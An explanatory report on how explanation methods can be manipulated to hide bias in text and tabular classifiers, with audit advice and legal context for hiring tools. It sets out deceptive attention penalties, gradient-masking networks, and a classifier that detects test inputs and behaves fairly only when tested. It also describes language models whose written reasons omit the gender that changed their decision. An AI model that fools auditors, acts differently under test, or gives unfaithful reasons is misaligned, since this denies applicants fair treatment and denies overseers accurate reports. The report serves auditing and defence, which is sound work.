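The second term is the average importance of the identity words in a comment, as measured by the developer's chosen explanation method, and $\alpha$ sets the term's strength. If the method is attention, training lowers the attention weights on identity words, much as Pruthi and colleagues' deceptive penalty lowered them on gendered words.

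They then repeated the comparison with swap effects on the BERT classifiers they had trained this way for race. The correlations for attention dropped substantially, most of all when the penalty had targeted attention. Those for occlusion and most methods based on gradient length hardly changed, and some improved. Integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, became less useful after training with gradient-based penalties.

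The decline probably occurred because the penalty weakened the connection between a word's attention weight and its influence, as it did in the experiments on gendered words. A less biased classifier also leaves less variation for any method to track, which could explain some of the decline, but that would have affected occlusion too.

A developer who is trying to make a classifier fairer can therefore disable an attention-based check by accident.

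The methods that held up also need careful interpretation. The correlation shows whether, within one classifier, comments with higher importance scores have larger swap effects. A penalty could divide every score by ten without changing the correlation. An auditor who saw only that the scores were low would be wrongly reassured, and would need swap results to discover that the scores still tracked the bias.

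### Why similar penalties can hide reliance or reduce it

The penalties also reduced bias, though not on every measure, and penalties on attention were among the more effective on BERT. With a penalty on integrated gradients, the gap between black and white groups in the share of toxic comments that BERT missed fell from 8.9 to 2.1 percentage points, and accuracy fell by one point. But the gap in accuracy between the groups grew from 1.6 to 3.3 points, even in the version chosen to keep that gap small.

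A penalty on attention can make a classifier fairer in one study and only make it look fairer in another. In both cases, the penalty acts on the attention weights, and training can reduce it either by making the network stop relying on the listed words or by routing their information another way.

One difference is how much the words help with the task. After the tenfold cut in the physician and surgeon data, gender alone gave the right label about 93% of the time, so a network could greatly reduce its task loss by keeping that information. Identity words probably help much less in recognising toxic comments, so a network would gain less by rerouting them.

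The other is how the developer chooses among the trained classifiers. Pruthi and colleagues kept the one with the lowest attention mass among those close to the original accuracy. Wang and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and chose the one with the highest harmonic mean of accuracy and fairness on separate validation comments:

$$H = \frac{2 \cdot \text{accuracy} \cdot (100 - \text{unfairness})}{\text{accuracy} + (100 - \text{unfairness})}$$

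Suppose the original classifier is 79% accurate and training produces the two candidates below. The numbers are invented. Unfairness here means the average swap effect.

| | Accuracy | Attention mass | Average swap effect | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate X | 79% | 0.01% | 3.6 points | 86.8 |
| Candidate Y | 78% | 0.50% | 0.5 points | 87.4 |

Selecting for low attention to gendered words gives candidate X, which still uses their information but has moved it elsewhere, while selecting for the harmonic mean gives candidate Y, which has mostly stopped using it. The harmonic mean favors Y because it includes the fairness measure, which depends on what happens when the gendered words change. Selecting by attention mass would therefore be a mistake here even for a developer who wasn't trying to hide anything.

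Wang and colleagues say their results are more favourable than those of earlier work because of their selection rule. This is plausible, but the studies also used different data and different forms of the penalty. Applying both rules to the same trained classifiers would test this directly.

Developers can also reduce reliance on identity words more simply, by training on copies of the texts with the groups swapped. In BERT, this cut the average swap effect for race from 3.64 points in the ordinary classifier to 0.55. Penalties on gradient times input cut it to 1.47 or 2.76, depending on the variant. However, training on swapped texts directly teaches a classifier to do well on the swap test, so a good result there is little evidence of whether it still relies on proxies. Webster and colleagues had found that gender-swapped training text could remove one kind of bias and leave another almost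 unchanged.

### Choosing the fairest of several classifiers

An employer comparing classifiers might want to pick the one that puts the least importance on gendered words. Wang and colleagues tested this way of choosing with seven versions of BERT, one ordinary and six trained with different techniques for reducing bias, and with four ways of prompting each language model. They ranked the versions by the average importance of identity words in up to 500 comments, then compared that ranking with the average swap effects on the test comments.

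No explanation method consistently did as well as simply running the swap test on the same validation comments. For the language models, the swap test ordered the versions correctly every time, although there were only four. It had a built-in advantage because the final ranking also used swap effects, but those effects are what the employer in this example would want to know.

Importance scores are hard to compare across classifiers because training can change their scale. In the earlier invented example, classifiers A and B gave "she" attention weights of 0.50 and 0.01, although the word contributed equally in both, so ranking them by attention would make B look far fairer. Within a single classifier, the scale stays the same from one text to the next, which is probably why the explanations were better at finding biased predictions than at finding the fairest model.

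### Manipulating gradients

Occlusion and gradients survived training that was meant to reduce bias. A developer who sets out to defeat them has other options.

Wang, Tuyls and colleagues, who falsified BERT's gradients by merging it with a second network, also used the method to conceal gender. The merged model adds the outputs of the two networks:

$$\tilde{f}(x) = f(x) + g(x)$$

The added network $g$ can have steep gradients and still hardly affect the prediction, because a function with many tiny ripples can be steep almost everywhere while its value barely changes. For example, $0.001\sin(10{,}000x)$ never exceeds 0.001, but its slope reaches 10.

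In the physician and surgeon task, they used a $g$ trained on film reviews to have large gradients on common words such as articles and prepositions. A gendered pronoun's average share of importance fell from 0.017 to 0.006. Before the change, a pronoun had 15% more importance than the average token, and afterwards it had 56% less.

Integrated gradients barely changed in this test, from 0.021 to 0.023, because the method adds up gradients along a path and small fluctuations cancel out. But when the team also trained the original network to have small gradients, in a test on film reviews, the share of reviews in which integrated gradients ranked the first word highest rose from 2.2% to 47.8%. The team recommends using several methods that differ as much as possible, but leaves open whether one model could fool them all.

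Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn’t Trust Me*, came close to that for tables of personal data. They retrained networks with a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to one sensitive feature $j$, such as gender:

$$\mathcal{L}' = \mathcal{L} + \frac{\alpha}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_{ij}} \right|$$

The penalty targets only gradients, but it lowered the feature's rank under all six explanation methods tested. In census data used to predict income, LIME ranked gender among the five most important features for about 4,029 people on average before retraining and 29 after. For SHAP, the number fell from 3,821 to almost zero. Accuracy on new data fell by 2.7 points, a larger loss than in the text experiments, and about 10% of the predicted labels changed.

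A gradient measures only how a network's output changes near a data point. If a table codes women as 0 and men as 1, the output can have zero slope at both values and still rise between them. The function $3x^2 - 2x^3$, for example, rises from 0 to 1 between these values but has zero slope at each. Dimanov and colleagues found that the retrained networks were more accurate than networks for which they had held the sensitive feature constant, which suggests that the retrained networks still used it.

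This can't be the whole explanation. Integrated gradients, which add up slopes between two inputs, should detect at least part of such a rise, but they also ranked gender low. Some of the retrained networks may really have relied on gender less. Retraining made some networks fairer and others less fair.

Wang and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion about similar penalties. They point out that Dimanov and colleagues tuned the training for accuracy and looked at the size of the importance scores without relating them to measured bias.

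### Classifiers that recognise a test

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, attacked LIME and SHAP. Many of the altered records that these methods create look unlike any real one, so a classifier can learn to recognise them and behave well only when someone is testing it:

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

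In their experiment on criminal defendants in Florida, the biased classifier $f$ predicted that every African American defendant would reoffend and that nobody else would. The harmless classifier $\psi$ used a made-up feature unrelated to race, and a third classifier determined which of the two made each prediction.

With LIME, the made-up feature replaced race as the most important one for every defendant in the test data, while the combined classifier gave the same predictions as the racist one. In one example, the coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0, and the made-up feature received 0.42. SHAP was harder to fool. Race was no longer the most important feature for 84% of defendants, and the combined classifier agreed with the racist one on 91% of them. *SHLIME* (2025) uses the same defendants to test a defence against the attack.

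The attack depends on a detector that tells altered records from real ones. When Slack and colleagues made the detector less accurate, race reappeared in the explanations. Occlusion in text may be vulnerable to the same attack. Job applications do not normally contain mask tokens or sentences with missing pronouns, so a classifier could learn to ignore gender whenever it came across them.

### What a swap test escapes and what it misses

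The manipulations described here would not work against a swap test, which replaces "she" with "he" and compares the classifier's outputs. Because the test measures outputs instead of gradients, an added network that hardly changes any output can't hide the effect of the swap. The test also detects a difference between the two outputs even if the function is flat around each input. A biography with the pronoun swapped usually reads like an ordinary one, so it is much harder to recognise as a test than a text with words removed.

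Swapping gendered words can still leave traces. A swap that changes the pronouns but keeps the first name produces "Mary" followed by "he", and a developer who expected such a test could train a detector for these mismatches. The auditor can check for this weakness by training a classifier to tell original texts from swapped ones. If this classifier does much better than guessing, the swaps need more work.

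The more serious gap is still unfairness that comes through proxies for gender. An early version of Dimanov and colleagues' paper gives an example with five people and a classifier that uses only a feature other than gender. Both men who deserve the good outcome get it, but the one woman who deserves it does not. An accurate explanation would give gender zero importance here, so it would miss the unfairness, and so would a swap test.

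Finding that kind of unfairness requires comparing outcomes between groups. *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) responds to Dimanov and colleagues by starting from such a comparison. It divides a measured gap between groups among the features so that the shares must add up to the whole gap. A developer might still shift shares between features, but the total gap would remain visible.

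The choice of words also matters, though perhaps less for explanations than for the swap. Wang and colleagues measured bias by swapping 222 words per gender. Explanations based on the importance of only five pronouns were almost as good at finding biased predictions as those based on the full list. Swapping only those five pronouns would leave "Mrs", "daughter" and "actress" in place, and a classifier could still use them in both versions of the text.

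## What auditors of hiring systems can conclude from attention

An employer may have to defend a hiring tool to a regulator, a court or a rejected applicant. The main rules in New York City and the European Union require selection rates, documentation, checks for bias and explanations, and the leading American lawsuit involves unequal outcomes. None of these requires attention weights, but the EU's right to an explanation doesn't exclude them, so a developer could still offer applications with words highlighted by attention weight as evidence.

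### Selection rates in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 covers automated tools that employers and employment agencies use in employment decisions. Under the final rule of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2023), an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

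The auditor calculates a selection rate for each sex and for each category of race or ethnicity, and compares it with the highest rate:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the category}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected category}}$$

If a tool selects 150 of 500 men (30%) and 96 of 400 women (24%), the impact ratio for women is 0.24/0.30 = 0.8. Federal guidelines on employee selection generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, so selecting one fewer woman would put this tool below the threshold. The ratio doesn't account for sample size. Selecting 15 of 50 men and 6 of 25 women also gives 0.8, but with so few applicants the difference could easily be due to chance.

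An auditor cannot tell from an impact ratio whether a tool relies on gendered words. Suppose a recruiter uses the physician and surgeon classifier to find surgeons. If physicians are the larger class, then after the tenfold cut in the data, 1,000 biographies would describe about 622 women, 5 or 6 of them surgeons, and 378 men, about 315 of them surgeons. A classifier that made no mistakes would select 0.9% of the women and 83% of the men, for an impact ratio of about 0.01. A deceptively trained classifier would also have a very low ratio, so the auditor could not use the ratio to tell the two classifiers apart.

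The ratio can be more informative when the auditor creates the applicants. An employer without enough historical data may rely on an audit that uses test data, according to Mondaq, a legal news service, but the published summary must explain why and describe where the data came from. Suppose the auditor writes a male and a female version of 100 résumés, and the tool selects 30 of the male versions and 24 of the female ones. The ratio is again 0.8, but the two groups now differ only in their gendered words, so those words must account for the difference. Changes in opposite directions would still cancel out in the ratio, so the auditor should also count how many résumés received different decisions for their two versions.

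The city planned to begin enforcement on 5 July 2023. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives the maximum civil penalty as $1,500 per violation per day and mentions the state comptroller's December 2025 audit of the law's enforcement. An employer can satisfy the law without anyone testing which words the tool's selections depend on.

### Postponed duties in the European Union

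The EU's AI Act treats recruitment systems as high-risk, but most of the resulting duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems used in employment.

From that date, developers will have to use training and test data that meet quality criteria, check for and correct biases, and write technical documentation to show that their systems comply. But the Act will cover a system already in use only if its design changes significantly after that date, except that systems used by public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private employer who installed a deceptively trained classifier in 2026 and didn't change its design could therefore remain outside these rules.

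A different part of the Act gives people a right to an explanation. The right applies when a decision based on a high-risk system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person considers the effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the current text (European Commission, *Article 86*), they can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

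Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 86*, and the amending law did not postpone it. However, the right it grants depends on the system being high-risk, and the rules that classify recruitment systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. It is therefore doubtful whether an applicant rejected in December 2026 can use it.

Article 86 does not name any method of explanation. An employer might send the applicant a copy of the application with "surgery" and "residency" highlighted, believing that the highlights show the main elements of the decision. The applicant would have no second version to compare, and so would be in the weakest position to detect deceptive training. The employer may not know about the training either if the highlights came from the developer.

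Some regulators can demand much more. The EU's AI Office can order companies to provide access to their AI systems and explain them. It can also appoint outside experts and fine companies for misleading answers to its requests. But its exclusive powers cover only certain systems, mainly those whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model and those that belong to very large online platforms or search engines (Council of the European Union, 2026). National authorities would normally oversee a small vendor's BiLSTM for sorting medical applications.

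It is debatable whether attention highlights from a deceptively trained classifier would count as misleading information. The network did compute those weights, but the claim that they show what the prediction depends on is false. A regulator would do better to ask the developer for a testable written statement, such as "replacing the gendered words changes no more than 1% of labels".

Under the amending law, developers may process sensitive personal data, such as data on race or health, to detect bias in high-risk systems, but only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. A swap test can use synthetic résumés, but comparing outcomes among real applicants of different races requires information about those applicants, so the exception matters more for that kind of audit.

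### Mobley v. Workday

One of the most closely watched American court cases on AI in hiring is about outcomes. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He alleges that employers using Workday's AI tools rejected every one of his more than 100 applications, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Workday denies wrongdoing.

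Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended its tools to discriminate but let the case continue on a theory of disparate impact. *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*, in the University of Miami Law Review, explains that intentional discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, whereas disparate impact means making decisions that have a discriminatory effect. Lin wrote that such an effect can be "proven through statistical evidence" (quoted in Mealey's, *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*). The plaintiffs therefore don't have to show which words the software relied on, and low attention on those words would not answer their claim.

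The plaintiffs also allege that Mobley's résumé could have indicated his race by proxy, because it lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college. Another plaintiff alleges that the tools can infer disability from signs such as gaps in employment, and the court let that claim go ahead in June 2026, as the law firm Duane Morris explains in *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. Neither clue would appear on a list of words that name a race or a disability.

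Workday told Fortune (2025) that its tools are "not trained to use—or even identify—protected characteristics". Pruthi and colleagues did not train their ordinary occupation classifiers to identify gender either, but those classifiers learned to use gendered words because the words helped them predict the occupation. This does not show that Workday's tools do the same, but a description of what a tool was meant to learn cannot rule it out, even if the description is true.

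In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants to join the age discrimination claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up this group and refuse the wider class action the plaintiffs want. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of these applicants, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages.

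Without ages, nobody can calculate selection rates by age from those data. An auditor who could run the software could do a swap test without knowing anyone's age, by changing graduation years or other signs of age on the same résumé and comparing the results.

Workday also argues that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and at nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features make no difference, because most applications fail with or without AI. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say that Workday's software handled more than 356 million applications in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. An auditor would need to compare success rates at the two groups of employers rather than applicants' accounts of failure.

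The hearing on both motions is on 9 March 2027, and the court has not yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

Other American rules are changing too. Mills reports that Connecticut's SB 5, which took effect on 1 October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. The law concerns responsibility for a decision and does not settle whether highlights are good evidence of how a tool reached it. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported Mobley earlier in the case and cited its guidance on the adverse impact of hiring software. That guidance has since disappeared, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

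### Unequal outcomes and the use of gendered words

A tool can produce equal or unequal outcomes whether or not it uses gendered words. The table shows two invented classifiers, each with 100 male and 100 female applicants. Classifier E selects every applicant without an employment gap. Classifier F selects applicants with a certain qualification but rejects a quarter of the qualified women because their applications contain "she".

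| | Classifier E | Classifier F |
|---|---|---|
| Men who meet the requirement | 30 | 30 |
| Women who meet the requirement | 18 | 40 |
| Men selected | 30 | 30 |
| Women selected | 18 | 30 |
| Impact ratio for women | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Decisions on women that change if "he" replaces "she" | 0 | 10 |

An audit of selection rates would flag classifier E but not classifier F, while a swap test would flag only F. The auditor needs both, and attention weights cannot replace either. In classifier E, a tiny attention weight on "she" would correctly indicate that the word doesn't matter, but women would still have a much lower chance of selection. In classifier F, deceptive training could make the weight just as tiny even though the word affects the classifier's decisions.

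Amazon's abandoned recruitment model shows how a proxy for gender can make bias harder to detect. Amazon trained the model on ten years of its own hiring data, in which men did better. The model penalised applicants for references to all-women colleges, according to ITPro's *Workday hit with claims its AI hiring systems are discriminatory*. A swap test limited to pronouns would have missed this penalty. Attention highlights might have exposed it, but only if the model gave the college's name a high weight and the auditor recognised it as a women's college.

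### Language models and written reasons

Auditors can also run swap tests on language models that screen résumés. They should swap details such as hobbies as well as names and pronouns, as Tan and colleagues did. They should also compare the results with those from ordinary paraphrases, as Yang and colleagues did.

A language model can write a reason for its decision, which most people would find easier to understand than highlighted words. To test whether such reasons are faithful, an auditor can collect the cases in which swapping gender changed the decision and count how many of the reasons mention gender. Suppose the swap changes 40 of 1,000 decisions and the reasons mention gender in 2 of those 40. The other 38 reasons omit a factor that changed the decision. An auditor who read only the reasons would see a woman rejected for "limited leadership experience" and would not know that the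 model accepted the same application when the gender was changed to male.

Models may be poor at reporting whether bias influenced their answers. In Wang and colleagues' study of toxic comments, asking a model whether bias had affected its answers did not help identify the biased answers. That model answered a direct question instead of writing its own reasons, so the result may not apply to hiring.

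Written reasons that omit gender can mislead in the same way as deceptive attention, by directing a reader to respectable factors while the decision depends on something else. Pruthi and colleagues produced deceptive attention by training models with a penalty for attending to particular words. A language model might omit gender without any such penalty, perhaps because people seldom give gender as a reason for rejecting someone and the model has learned to write as they do.

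A model's written reasons are also less closely connected to its decision than its attention weights, which are at least part of the calculation. A reason written after the decision cannot have affected it, and although one written beforehand can, the model can still read "she" in the résumé at the same time.

### Auditing with highlights only

What an auditor can find out depends on the access the developer gives. The BiLSTM that Pruthi and colleagues trained with the weaker penalty tells physicians from surgeons with 96.4% accuracy and puts 0.08% of its attention on gendered words.

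An auditor who has only the highlights sees strong colour on words like "medicine" and none on "Ms.". A classifier trained without gendered words could produce the same highlights, so the auditor cannot tell whether this one ignores gender or uses it without highlighting it.

Seeing attention weights as numbers instead of colours helps an auditor only a little. Pruthi and colleagues report that gendered words make up 6.5% of the tokens in these biographies. Equal weights would give these words about 6.5% of the attention, roughly 80 times what they receive. An auditor could reasonably ask the developer about this gap, but ordinary training can also lower the weights on words that do not help with classification. A developer could also avoid the question by reducing the attention less. When Habacker and colleagues repeated the experiment, the same penalty left 3.7% of the attention on gendered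 words, which would look unremarkable.

Keeping the list of impermissible tokens secret would not prevent deception. Pruthi and colleagues suggest that a developer who doesn't know the list could penalise the words that receive the most attention. In this task, an ordinary BiLSTM puts half its attention on gendered words, so they would probably be among the first words penalised.

An auditor who has nothing but highlights with little colour on gendered words should report that the evidence does not settle the question.

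### Auditing with queries

An auditor who can submit texts to the classifier and read the results can swap the gendered words and check whether the label changes. The BiLSTM is more accurate than the anonymised baseline, which suggests that some labels would change. Biographies with few clues to the occupation are good ones to test, because they give the classifier less evidence besides the gendered words.

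The number of biographies matters. If swapping changes the label in a share $p$ of all biographies, the probability that a random sample of $n$ shows no change at all is:

$$(1-p)^n$$

In De-Arteaga and colleagues' swap test, 4.6% of the recurrent network's predictions changed. At that rate, an auditor needs 64 biographies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one change, and at a rate of 0.5%, 598. Finding no change in 50 biographies rules out only rates above about 6%, with 95% confidence. Comparing probabilities instead of labels can reveal an effect with far fewer texts.

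Commercial tools may not show probabilities. Workday's Candidate Skills Match rates how well the skills of the applicants it scores fit a job as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", according to an order from the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025). Suppose a similar tool computes a score from 0 to 100 and reports everything from 60 to 79 as "good". If replacing "he" with "she" lowers a score from 78 to 62, the auditor sees no change. The same drop would move an applicant with a score of 70 from "good" to "fair". An auditor who sees only the categories therefore needs to test many résumés, including some near the boundaries.

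The auditor must also query the version that the employer uses. Workday says that each customer switches on and configures the disputed features, and that two companies built them with different training data. A good result for one customer's configuration may not hold for another's.

### Auditing with the classifier's weights

An auditor with a copy of the trained network can run any number of swap tests without the developer seeing the texts. They can also find out how the gender information reaches the prediction, for instance by checking whether the vector at "practices" changes when "Mr." replaces "Ms.".

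Setting the attention weights on the gendered words to zero and checking whether the label changes could mislead an auditor. The physician and surgeon classifier would probably keep its labels, as the BiLSTM in the gender task did, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that the classifier does not use gendered words. Replacing the words in the input avoids this mistake.

Auditors cannot tell from the trained network whether the developer meant to deceive anyone, because ordinary training can also produce long vectors or mix information between words.

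### Auditing with the training code and data

An auditor can most easily find the penalty in the training code, where it appears as an extra term in the objective, along with a list of words. The code may also contain the rule for choosing a checkpoint. The auditor can then remove the penalty and retrain the classifier, which took about an hour for the BiLSTM in the replication. If attention on gendered words rises sharply while accuracy stays the same, as the original results suggest it would, the penalty changed the explanation much more than the performance.

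Retraining can also reveal missing code. Suppose the developer's code contains no penalty, and five classifiers trained with it all put 40% to 60% of their attention on gendered words, but the delivered classifier puts 0.08% there. The developer probably did not use that code to produce the delivered classifier. Auditors need several training runs because attention can vary a lot between them.

An auditor could see from the training data why the classifier learned to use gender, since the tenfold cut made gendered words very good predictors of the label. An employer's past hiring decisions could contain a similar but less extreme pattern.

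Auditors still need the swap test even with this much access. The code shows that the developer penalised attention to gendered words, but it may not show whether the finished classifier relies on those words or whether the developer meant to deceive anyone.

Pruthi and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer could use their method to mislead regulators, but they do not identify a deployed system that has used it. Bot Mutiny, BIN 1230 and Duane Morris describe allegations in the Workday case about unequal outcomes and proxies, not falsified explanations. The lack of a known example is only slightly reassuring, because an audit of selection rates does not examine explanations, and someone who sees only the highlighted words could not tell that an explanation was falsified.
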